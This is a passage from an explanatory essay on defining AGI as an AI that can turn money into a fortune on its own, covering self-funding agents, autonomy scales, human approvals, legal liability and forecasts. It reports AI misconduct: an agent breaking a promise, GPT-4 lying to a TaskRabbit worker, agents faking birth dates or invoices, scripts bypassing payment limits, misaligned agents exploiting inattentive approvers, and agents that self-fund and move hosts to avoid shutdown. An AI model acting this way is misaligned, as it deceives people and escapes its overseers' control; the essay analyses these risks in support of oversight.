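An agent could pass a test of money-making without legally owning anything, because it can control an account that belongs to a company or a person. Luna could spend the $100,000 at Andon Market, but the money wasn't legally Luna's. A person can also own an account without knowing what an agent is doing with it.

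### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that controlled its earnings could use them to keep itself running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) describes an AI system that earns enough to sustain its own operation and needs no continuing human help. The paper divides progress toward such a system into four levels. At the first, a person pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host. At the third, it could move to other computers if one host shut it down. At the fourth, it could also revise its own methods and software as conditions changed.

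To pay for itself, the agent has to satisfy a break-even condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C_{\text{model}} + C_{\text{tools}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{fees}} + C_{\text{retries}}$$

Here 𝔼[*R*] is the system's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, making payments, and repeating failed work.

Many of the tools an agent would need to acquire resources already exist. Software can control a cryptocurrency wallet, some providers of AI models and computing accept cryptocurrency, and agents can hire people for physical jobs through a platform called RentAHuman. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or about $168 a week. An agent with that income and that model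 would have about $32 left for all other costs, and the blog income might not last.

Agents still don't make a profit reliably. Qu and colleagues also point out that errors build up during long jobs, and that it is hard to let an agent change its own software without breaking something that used to work. Some of their evidence is out of date, since the best models now score far higher on the Remote Labor Index than the agents they cited in April. The losses in the trials with real money are better evidence that agents still fall short.

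Qu and colleagues note that an agent could support itself by earning a profit in one narrow field, as the imaginary trading program could. Such a system would be harder to stop by cutting off its funding, whether or not it was AGI.

### Six agents and three jobs a day

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to earn the energy they needed to stay active in small simulated worlds. Each of the 24 main worlds had six identical agents, based on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay active, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. An agent that ran out of energy could no longer take part. There were three cybersecurity puzzles each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

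The agents could send messages, give each other energy, vote and run for office. Zhang and Shang didn't tell them what economic strategy to follow. In six of the 12 worlds in the main comparison, the elected leader decided who could work on the puzzles. In the other six, the leader didn't have this power and the software assigned the work at random.

The agents made 86 transfers of energy in these 12 worlds, though two worlds had none. Of the 34 transfers to agents that had too little energy for the next daily charge, 32 gave them enough to cover it. Some agents made loans, and others offered access to work in return for votes. One candidate promised a supporter one of the three jobs, won the election and gave the jobs to others. It later admitted breaking the promise.

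Giving the leader control over jobs increased inequality. Zhang and Shang measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. The average of the coefficients for energy and for access to work rose by 0.085. Leaders gave themselves more of the work, but their control also had benefits that an inequality measure alone doesn't measure. Fewer days passed with jobs unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter.

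The agents clearly failed to meet Qu and colleagues' break-even condition. They solved 62 of the roughly 900 puzzles available in the 12 worlds and earned 944 units of energy. Their 18,349 uses of the model would have consumed about 1,470 units, more than they earned, even before the daily charge. The average agent lasted about 11 days.

Zhang and Shang also changed the rules in smaller groups of four worlds. Agents rescued one another about as often without the instruction to survive. When running out of energy had no consequences, there was only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. The agents still competed for control of the work, though, and held 89 contested elections.

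Training may explain this behavior, even though it might look like power-seeking for its own sake because the agents no longer needed the energy. Their developers trained them to complete tasks, which may have made solving puzzles appealing, and their training text contains many examples of people competing in elections. Almost the entire fall in transfers came from the GPT worlds, and all of the increase in promises of work came from the DeepSeek worlds. With only two worlds of each kind, it is hard to know whether either pattern would recur.

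Zhang and Shang also ran one world without paid work, in which the agents exchanged 83 messages but no energy. They concluded that communication and a way to make transfers weren't enough to create trade in that world. One run can't show how much the lack of work mattered, especially since a separate limit on model use stopped all six agents while they still had energy. In every world, the researchers supplied the voting system, the transfer tool and any jobs, so the agents were choosing how to use an economy that people had largely built.

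## Oversight and the meaning of "on its own"

An agent that controls money can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, so people who run one usually keep some control over it. Under the open-goal definition, however, a system has to achieve its goal on its own, which can mean at least four things:

- Nobody tells the system which steps to take.
- Nobody approves its actions.
- Nobody else does any of the work.
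- Nobody can stop it.

The definition only requires the system to work without step-by-step instructions. If a potter has to tell the agent to sell teapots, find a factory and charge $48 each, the goal is no longer open-ended. But an agent that works all this out for itself is pursuing an open-ended goal, even if it asks before paying the factory, hires a photographer and shuts down whenever the potter tells it to.

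The published versions differ in how much human approval and labor they allow. Suleyman's 2023 test lets a person give approval at "various points", and he thought passing it would show that "semi-autonomous AIs" could do much of the work of business. Fridman's AI chief executive may employ people, Byrnes doesn't say how much help his founder may have, and Andon Labs banned human help from its 77-hour trial. None of these versions requires a system that people can't stop. Similarly, a board's power to fire a chief executive doesn't make the executive less able to run the company.

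It can be hard to tell how much people have contributed to what a system does. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The testers suggested using the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, and GPT-4 got a worker there to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the testers prompted GPT-4 to reason before it answered, and it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. GPT-4 made up the excuse but didn't come up with the idea of hiring someone, so it showed less of a founder's resourcefulness than the episode might suggest.

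### How researchers grade autonomy

Engineers sorted automation into levels long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea equipment. Carmakers and regulators use a similar scale for self-driving cars.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes six levels of autonomy in addition to its levels of AGI. At Level 0 people do everything without AI. At Level 1 people use AI for small tasks, such as checking grammar, and at Level 2 it does more substantial work when a person asks. At Level 3 people and AI collaborate as equals. At Level 4 the AI leads, while a person gives guidance or does some subtasks. At Level 5 the AI is fully autonomous.

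An agent that passed Suleyman's test would probably be at Level 4, since a person would still have to open the bank account and sign the contracts. The DeepMind team thinks that better AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but not necessarily the right choice. For example, even when self-driving cars are widely available, some people will want to drive for pleasure, and learners will need to practice.

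Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on the role of the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". If the potter's agent always had the same model and tools, it could still work at any of their five levels:

| Level | The potter's role | How the business runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The potter plans everything and asks the agent for help, such as a draft listing |
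| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the potter can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the potter's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the potter only for passwords, problems it can't solve and consequential actions, such as signing a contract |
| 5 | Observer | The potter can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off, but can't give it any other input |

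Suleyman's agent would also be at Level 4 on this scale. Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, is at Level 4 too if SFGate is right that people approve its decisions. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents were close to Level 5, because the staff gave them one instruction and later switched two off.

The two scales define full autonomy differently. The DeepMind team assumes that a fully autonomous AI "knows when to consult humans", whereas Feng and colleagues' Level 5 agent has no way to consult anyone. An agent that ran the potter's business for a year and asked one question, about a lawsuit, could therefore be at the top of DeepMind's scale but not at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale.

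Other definitions differ even more. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". An international standard quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention. The open-goal definition doesn't require this ability. The potter wants an agent that can switch from teapots to mugs but keeps trying to make money.

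*Defining AI Agents* stated in September 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation. This claim is clearly true under the paper's own definition, which requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight or control. It is less clearly true under Feng and colleagues' definition, because an agent can run without approvals and still be bad at its job, as Bottleneck Labs' agents were.

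### The scoring problem

*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) distinguishes autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right. An agent has the capability if it can make sound decisions with little oversight, and it has the right if its owner allows it to carry them out. A definition of AGI should presumably be about capability. But a test that counts approvals as human help also measures what the agent is allowed to do, or what it is willing to do without asking.

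Suppose two equally skilled agents each find a factory that will make 1,000 teapots for $20,000, negotiate the same contract, and later sell the teapots for $35,000. One agent signs the contract immediately. The other sends it to the potter it works for with a note about the risks, and signs after the potter approves. If the test forbids approvals, only the first agent passes, even though both made the same decisions and the potter did nothing but approve the contract.

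Most owners would prefer the agent that asked, since $20,000 is a lot of money to commit without warning. But a test that forbids approvals gives developers a reason to train agents not to ask. In Andon Labs' trial, the model that relied least on people was also the one that entered false birth dates.

The same mistake can affect safety rules. Feng and colleagues note that some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn revenue without help as a sign of danger. They argue that an agent that only needs a person to click "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no help, even though it looks safer by that standard.

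To test whether an agent needs only simple approval, an evaluator could pair it with someone who approves everything. If the agent still reaches the target, it didn't need human judgment. This test would be reckless with a large amount of real money, but easy in a simulation.

Feng and colleagues propose a more general method, assisted evaluation. An evaluator first runs the agent with no human involvement. If the agent fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needed. This measures dependence well, but an agent trained to wait for permission might fail the first run because nobody answers. Repeated runs also use a lot of resources, though Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects.

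### Approvals agreed in advance

A simpler solution is to make the approvals part of the test. The rules might require the agent to ask before signing any contract worth more than $5,000. A person would then have to answer yes or no within 12 hours, without giving advice. Under these rules, the agent that asked about the teapots would pass, while the agent that signed without asking would break the rules.

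This fixes the incentive but adds delays. In the six-month version of Suleyman's test, an agent has 180 days to turn $100,000 into $1 million. If it asks for approval 90 times and waits 12 hours each time, it spends 45 days waiting. If its money didn't grow during those 45 days but otherwise grew at the rate needed to reach $1 million in 180 days, it would finish with about $562,000. A sensible agent would do other work while it waited, so the real loss should be smaller. Some delays would still make it miss deals, because a supplier with one cheap batch of clay may not hold it overnight.

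A higher spending limit would mean fewer delays but less protection. The agent could also avoid the limit by splitting an $8,000 order into two $4,000 orders, so the rules would have to cover related payments.

The person may also stop paying attention. One request every two days is manageable, but the owner of a thousand copies of the agent would receive about 500 a day. Feng and colleagues warn that bored users may approve requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually getting them used to riskier actions. A test that includes approvals should therefore report how many requests the person refused and how long each decision took.

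### The limits that "make money" leaves out

The potter's unstated limits, such as the law, honesty and the shop's reputation, overlap but aren't the same. Suing a customer over a bad review might be legal and involve no lies, but it could still drive other customers away.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare specifying an AI's goals to writing a contract. No contract covers every situation, and people fill the gaps with shared norms. An AI's goals are similarly hard to specify in full, so nobody can be sure exactly what the finished system is trying to achieve. Hadfield and Koh ask how to build agents that can fill gaps the way people do, which the agent that sent false invoices clearly failed to do.

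The potter could write rules, choose an agent with good judgment or require approvals. Suppose a supplier offers the agent a cheaper glaze that contains lead, which can leach into tea. A rule against lead glazes would work only if the potter had thought of it. The rule "obey the law" is broader, but the agent would have to realize that there might be a law about glazes and look it up.

Good judgment would cover cases the potter never imagined. An agent that cared about its customers would reject the glaze even in a country where it was legal. But the potter can't inspect an agent's judgment as easily as a list of rules, and an agent that behaves well in a hundred ordinary situations may behave badly in an unusual one.

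Requiring approval may add less safety than it seems to, because the potter can only judge what the agent reports. If the agent asks, "Switch to a new glaze and save $400 a month?", the potter will probably say yes. The agent has to recognize that the lead in the glaze matters and mention it, so the approval depends on the same judgment it was supposed to check. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that actions that seem safe individually can be harmful together. The potter might approve a list of addresses, a new email service and a discount offer on three different days without realizing that they add up to a spam campaign.

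Employers already combine these methods. A new manager usually has some firm rules, a spending limit and the freedom to use common sense about everything else. The same approach would suit the potter's agent, with a low spending limit that rose once the agent had a good record. A test of the open-goal definition could also use such rules, disqualifying any attempt that broke the law or deceived customers, however much money it made.

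### Who signs and who is responsible

In much of the world, software can already form a contract without being a party to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to make a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that the software's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. If a potter's software agent orders 1,000 teapots, the potter will usually own them and have to pay for them.

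Courts have also held companies responsible for what their software did. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The law is harder to apply when nobody intended the terms of a deal. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in 2020, trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether the seller had known that the buyers were mistaken. Since the software knew nothing in the legal sense, the court looked at what its programmer had known and intended, and upheld the trades. That approach suits a program that follows fixed instructions, but it would be much less helpful for an agent told to make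 money, because its programmers may never have thought about the goods it trades, let alone a particular contract.

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to adapt the law, one of which is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company legally responsible for everything it does. People who deal with the agent would then know whom to sue. But the law rarely holds people responsible for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent, and even strict rules on defective products have exceptions. When a person acts for someone else, the law also limits the employer's liability to actions within the authority the employer gave or appeared to give. The limits of an agent's authority are hard to determine when its only instruction is "go make $1 million".

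The other way is to make the agent a legal person, as the law did with corporations. It could then own property, and sue and be sued in its own name. This would protect people the agent harmed only if it had assets that a court could seize. If an agent with $500 sold lamps that started a fire that did $50,000 in damage, the victim could recover at most $500 from it, while the potter might owe nothing. A legislature could require agents with legal personhood to carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to find out how reliable each agent was.

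Either system would need to identify agents and keep records about them. Hadfield and Koh note that businesses can sue and be sued only because they have registered identities, and that AI agents have no equivalent. They ask whether an agent that breaks a contract by accident should permanently lose access to the market. A lasting record would discourage cheating, but it could also exclude an agent whose developer had since fixed the fault. An agent might also falsify its record, or its owner could copy it and register the copy under a new name.

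Moral responsibility raises a similar problem. Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when nobody has enough control over a machine to deserve the blame for what it does. Calderonio imagines an automatic car factory that starts only when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to work without it. Calderonio argues that the robots haven't really decided anything, because they depend on people to start them and give them a purpose. Unlike a person who is asked to do something, they can't refuse to start.

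This is a good reason not to put all the blame on the machine, but it doesn't show how much the potter deserves. Calderonio accepts that holding one person fully responsible for an unforeseeable redesign may be too harsh. An agent that runs for years weakens the potter's link to the outcome further, because the potter presses the button once and the agent then makes thousands of decisions. Yang and Zhai argue that people who hand over decisions implicitly accept responsibility for the results, as when a car's owner lets an AI do all the driving. That seems fair when the owner knew the risks, but less fair if the developer knew about a fault and didn't mention it.

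### Whether to build such systems

Suleyman called for a discussion and probably a pause because he worried that letting agents complete tasks "out in the wild" was full of security and ethical problems. In September 2026 his division, Microsoft AI, published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its models. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that he described the code as a constitution of sorts.

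Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models is 37 pages long and is intended to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

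An agent that followed this code would sometimes make less money than it could. If it could reach $1 million only by sending more emails than its provider allowed, it would have to earn less. A test based only on the final balance would rank it below an agent that broke the limit. The code is still compatible with Suleyman's 2023 test, because that test allows a person to approve decisions and never requires an agent to resist control.

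Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, go further and argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They reviewed AI products and research and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They focus on code, which makes sense because an agent that can write programs may be able to get around its limits. For example, if the potter's payment tool blocks payments over $500, the agent could write a script that pays through another service.

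They give the example of an agent that can use its user's bank account to shop, and could therefore empty the account. In early 2025 they wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases without approval. Since then, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs have given agents bank accounts and let them spend.

Their most dramatic example is from 1980, when US warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning with other systems and found the error. This is a strong argument for human control over irreversible decisions, but a weaker one for human control over decisions the agent can soon undo, such as the price of a teapot.

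Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems that people can override. They acknowledge that others think fully autonomous AI could compensate for human error, and that some philosophers expect any AGI to be fully autonomous. They reply that people should always keep some control over AGI if it is built. This position conflicts with the open-goal definition only if "on its own" means that nobody can intervene.

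There is also an economic case for giving agents more freedom. Yang and Zhai point out that limits on an agent's authority can rule out the best decision. Human approval can make decisions worse. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. They also cite a theoretical model in which the final decision should go to whoever is most likely to correct an existing error relative to their chance of introducing a new one. That is usually a person at present, but Hadfield and Koh see no reason why it must remain so.

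Suppose the potter reviews 100 contracts that an agent wants to sign. Each good contract would earn $1,000 and each bad one would lose $5,000. The potter catches half of the bad contracts but also rejects 5 percent of the good ones.

| Bad contracts out of 100 | Losses the potter prevents | Profits the potter gives up | Net effect of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $25,000 | $4,500 | Gain of $20,500 |
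| 1 | $2,500 | $4,950 | Loss of $2,450 |

As the agent improves, asking the same careful potter for approval goes from being valuable to being a small expense, even before counting the delays. Competition would then pressure businesses to stop asking.

Rare disasters change the result. If one contract in 1,000 would lose $1 million and the potter caught half of these disasters too, approvals would prevent another $50,000 of losses on average for every 100 contracts. The potter should keep reviewing large or irreversible commitments long after reviewing small ones stops making sense. But an owner who has gone years without a disaster may conclude that the approvals are useless and drop them.

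Feng and colleagues suggest that independent organizations could issue "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting. The developer would have to provide evidence that the agent stays within that level, and the organization would then run its own tests. If the potter's agent had a certificate for Level 4 and the developer gave it a new tool, such as a way to borrow money, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

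## Forecasting AGI by this definition

Under the open-goal definition, forecasters can predict whether a system will turn $100,000 into $1 million by a certain date, then check the result against a bank statement. But profit also depends on luck, markets and the law. A recession could delay that result by years, and a law against AI-run company accounts could prevent it altogether, even if the AI was capable of it.

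A system also can't pass a test that nobody runs. For any deadline:

$$P(\text{reported pass}) = P(\text{published trial}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{published trial})$$

A forecast of 12 percent could mean that a trial is 90 percent likely and has about a 13 percent chance of success, or that a trial is only 30 percent likely but has a 40 percent chance of success. Two people with these views would give the same forecast while disagreeing a great deal about AI. Secrecy adds to the ambiguity, because someone whose agent reliably multiplied money by ten might prefer to keep using it quietly.

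### Suleyman's two years

In July 2023, Suleyman wrote that something like a pass "could be as little as two years away", which gives an earliest plausible date rather than a most likely one. A press account quoted by Language Log stated the forecast more firmly, reporting that he "expects" AI to pass within about two years.

He gave no probability, so the forecast is hard to grade. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If he thought a pass by July 2025 had a 10 percent chance, he would score 0.01, and if he thought it had a 90 percent chance, he would score 0.81. His own wording suggests a probability closer to 10 percent, while the press account suggests one closer to 90 percent.

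No published trial had come close by July 2025. Claude's first month in charge of Anthropic's office shop had ended in a loss.

By December 2026, much of what Suleyman thought was missing existed. He had described connections between AI and banking systems as still in development, but agents now had bank accounts, debit cards and payment services. They had bought advertising, ordered stock and hired staff. But Andon Market, which started with the same amount of money as his test, was spending more than it took in, and all fifteen businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Suleyman was right about most of the tools, but his two-year timeline, if read as a prediction, was too optimistic about profit.

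### Existing forecasts

In 2024, Spirit59 asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”*, whether an AI would pass Suleyman's test before 2030. Their combined estimate was 13 percent that autumn. It later reached 17.8 percent, with a wide spread of 8 to 61 percent. By September 2025 it was 12 percent, from 62 forecasters.

The same site's users were far more confident that AI would master conversation. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), they gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass a demanding version of Turing's original test by the same deadline. They evidently expected AI to match human conversation well before it could trade as people do.

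They were also pessimistic about AI chief executives. When Spirit59's question stood at 13 percent, the forecast date for the first large company openly run by an AI was January 2082, though it later moved to August 2053. Even 2053 seems very late if the forecast is only about ability, but a board also has to be willing to appoint an AI, and the appointment has to be legal.

Manifold, where people bet with play money, has had several similar questions. One of them, *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, allowed the AI 12 months and required a credible report by August 2026. The AI could hire a designer but had to decide for itself whether the design was good enough, and its owners could do only what the law required a person to do. In April 2025 the estimated probability was 15 percent. None of the published trials would justify a "yes".

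The closest match to the open-goal definition is Manifold's question *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*. The AI had to start with at most $100 and an instruction as abstract as "go and earn money". Theft and gambling didn't count. One user asked what would happen if 100 AIs bet on sports and one of them won $10,000. The question's creator replied that this wouldn't count because it could easily happen by chance. The creator was right, since at fair odds each AI would have up to a 1 percent chance of turning $100 into $10,000, and the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeded could be about 63 percent. In December 2025, shortly before the deadline, the market's estimate of the probability of a yes was 11 percent.

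An AI agent called Terminator2 wrote another of the questions, *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio*. It asked whether any AI agent would earn more than 10 percent on prediction market bets by the end of 2026, with at least ten positions and a public record. The estimated probability rose from 45 percent to 88 percent by February 2026, after a user pointed to a successful bot called Dagonet.

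It was hard to prove that Dagonet qualified. Its bets were public, but its balance included loans, bonuses and withdrawals, and nobody had shown that its owner wasn't directing it. Terminator2 had also bet on "yes" while keeping the power to decide the answer. It disclosed the bet, but a serious question should have an independent judge.

| Question | Requirement | Latest estimate | Highest chance from fair bets alone |
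|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Suleyman's test | $100,000 to $1 million before 2030 | 12% (September 2025) | 10% |
| Manifold, net income | A gain of $1 million from $100,000, reported by August 2026 | 15% (April 2025) | 9% |
| Manifold, "go and earn money" | A gain of $10,000 from $100 by 2026 | 11% (December 2025) | 1% |
| Terminator2, betting portfolio | A gain of 10% by the end of 2026 | 88% (February 2026) | 91% |

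The last column shows how likely an agent could be to succeed by luck alone in one attempt if the rules allowed betting. Terminator2's question had by far the highest estimate, but an agent with no skill could have up to a 91 percent chance of a 10 percent gain by betting.

These estimates are also based on very little trading. Only 11 people had traded on Manifold's net income question. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that a market on the fate of Iran's leader, in which several thousand people had invested $6 million, had probably reached the most accurate estimate possible. The estimates for both million-dollar questions also predate the real-money trials of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what informed people think now.

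### A question with full rules

A better question would settle the arguments in advance. For example: "In a trial completed before January 1, 2030, will an AI system turn $100,000 into at least $1 million in at least five of ten attempts?" The rules could be:

1. The instruction is "Make as much money as you can in 180 days, within the law." Nobody suggests what to sell.
2. Each attempt starts with $100,000 and a new company that has no customers or stock. The system may not borrow money or accept gifts or investment.
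3. People may open accounts, sign documents that legally need a person's signature, and answer yes or no within 12 hours when the system requests a payment over $5,000. They may not give advice. The system may hire people at its own expense.
4. The organizers announce all ten attempts in advance, use the same system throughout and publish every result. The system may use the same line of business in at most two attempts. Profits from gambling or financial trading don't count.
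5. An independent auditor calculates the final balance 60 days after the attempt ends, deducting refunds, wages, taxes and the public price of all the computing. Unsold stock is worth nothing, and payments from people connected to the organizers don't count.
6. An attempt fails if the auditor finds that the system broke the law, deceived customers or suppliers, or billed anyone for work they hadn't ordered.
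7. The first trial to follow these rules settles the question. If nobody completes one in time, the question is void.

If the attempts were independent, an unskilled system with a 10 percent chance of passing each one would have only about a 0.16 percent chance of passing five or more. A "no" would be less conclusive, because even a system that passed half the time would often get fewer than five passes.

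Counting the cost of computing is a good reason to keep Suleyman's large stake of $100,000. Bottleneck Labs' agents each cost about $400 to run for three days, or $24,000 over 180 days at the same rate. That would be almost a quarter of Suleyman's stake, but more than twice a stake of $10,000. Agents can reduce this cost by using smaller models or pausing, and these rules would give them a reason to do so.

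An attempt takes 180 days of business plus a 60-day wait, so the last one would have to begin by early May 2029, and a system released that summer would be too late. Because the question is void without a trial, it measures only how likely a system is to pass. Forecasting whether anybody will spend $1 million on stakes requires a second question.

### Simulated and real profit

Many AI forecasts extend a trend line, but extending the one from Andon Labs' simulated vending business to $1 million isn't meaningful, because one vending machine could never sell that much. The best models' final balances have risen by an average of $822 a month. At that rate, the record would take about 100 years to climb from $15,515 to $1 million. If it doubled every year, it would take six.

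A trend in real profit would look different, because a small improvement can turn a losing business into one that grows quickly. Suppose the potter's agent pays $2.60 for each visitor to its shop, about what Claude Fable 5.2 spent per click, and makes $60 on each teapot before advertising. If 4 percent of visitors buy one, the agent loses 20 cents per visitor, and more advertising increases the loss. If 5 percent buy one, it makes 40 cents per visitor and should advertise much more. A long series of losses therefore doesn't show that profit is far away.

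But the growth might not last. If other agents bid for the same advertisements and raised the price of a visitor to $3.10, the improved agent would lose money again. A simulation can give every new model the same customers and suppliers, which makes the scores easy to compare. In a real market, the agent's rivals improve too. Better models might therefore raise the simulated balance year after year while real profits stayed flat.

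Forecasters would learn more from repeating a real trial every few months and recording what share of the businesses covered their costs. Including some experienced human founders each time would help show whether the agents or market conditions had improved.

### Claims that AGI had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the model after it would probably cross "most people's AGI threshold".

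Three days after the release, Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such announcement of the year, after one in March in a conversation with Fridman. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that on an earnings call in August, he had dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, so Huang had a commercial reason to praise it. He could still be right, but his commercial interest is a good reason to ask what he meant.

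The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, addressed that question in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither man had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". It added that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and compared Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed.

One of the most impressive results was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games with no written instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96 percent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn quickly and work out a hidden goal. But each game has a goal that its designers chose, whereas an agent told to make money has to decide what to aim for. According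 to Information Age, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check.

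Whether Astra is AGI depends heavily on the definition:

| Definition of AGI | Relevant evidence | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Language models could already do this in 2023 | Yes |
| Learns new skills efficiently | ARC-AGI-3 results | Largely, at least in games |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 20.8 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index | No |
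| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | No agreed measure | Depends on which people and which tasks |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Requires 100 percent; GPT-5 scored 57 percent | Not shown |
| Originates important new ideas | Mathematical results, but on problems that people had posed | Not shown |
| Achieves an open-ended goal on its own | A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales from five businesses | No |

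Memory is one of the disputed points. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a model stores what it learns internally or writes it on a scratchpad, as long as the system adapts to its user. His view fits the open-goal definition, since a founder who keeps good notes can run a business. But the notes have to work well enough over months, and that would have to be judged by results.

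*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) also sorted the definitions and settled on "proto-AGI". The hardest standard in that list comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who imagines training a system on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Speed is very useful in business, so a system could meet the open-goal definition long before it satisfied Hassabis or Goertzel.

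The critics have problems with shifting standards too. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that the scientist Gary Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". It also criticizes Marcus for turning to a list of ten tasks from a bet instead of using Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which he had helped develop. Marcus and Miles Brundage had agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but Forrester thinks several of them look more like superintelligence. With a forecasting question whose rules were fixed in advance, neither side could change its standard later.

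Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agreed, but told Information Age that OpenAI still needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### AI that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also tries to avoid the term. In January 2026, Cotra rejected a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, saying that it couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine, for example. That example may have been out of date by June, when Anthropic's original office machine was apparently doing well.

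Cotra proposes a much harder milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems and machinery that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do this work. As materials ran short, they would also have to invent new technology. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

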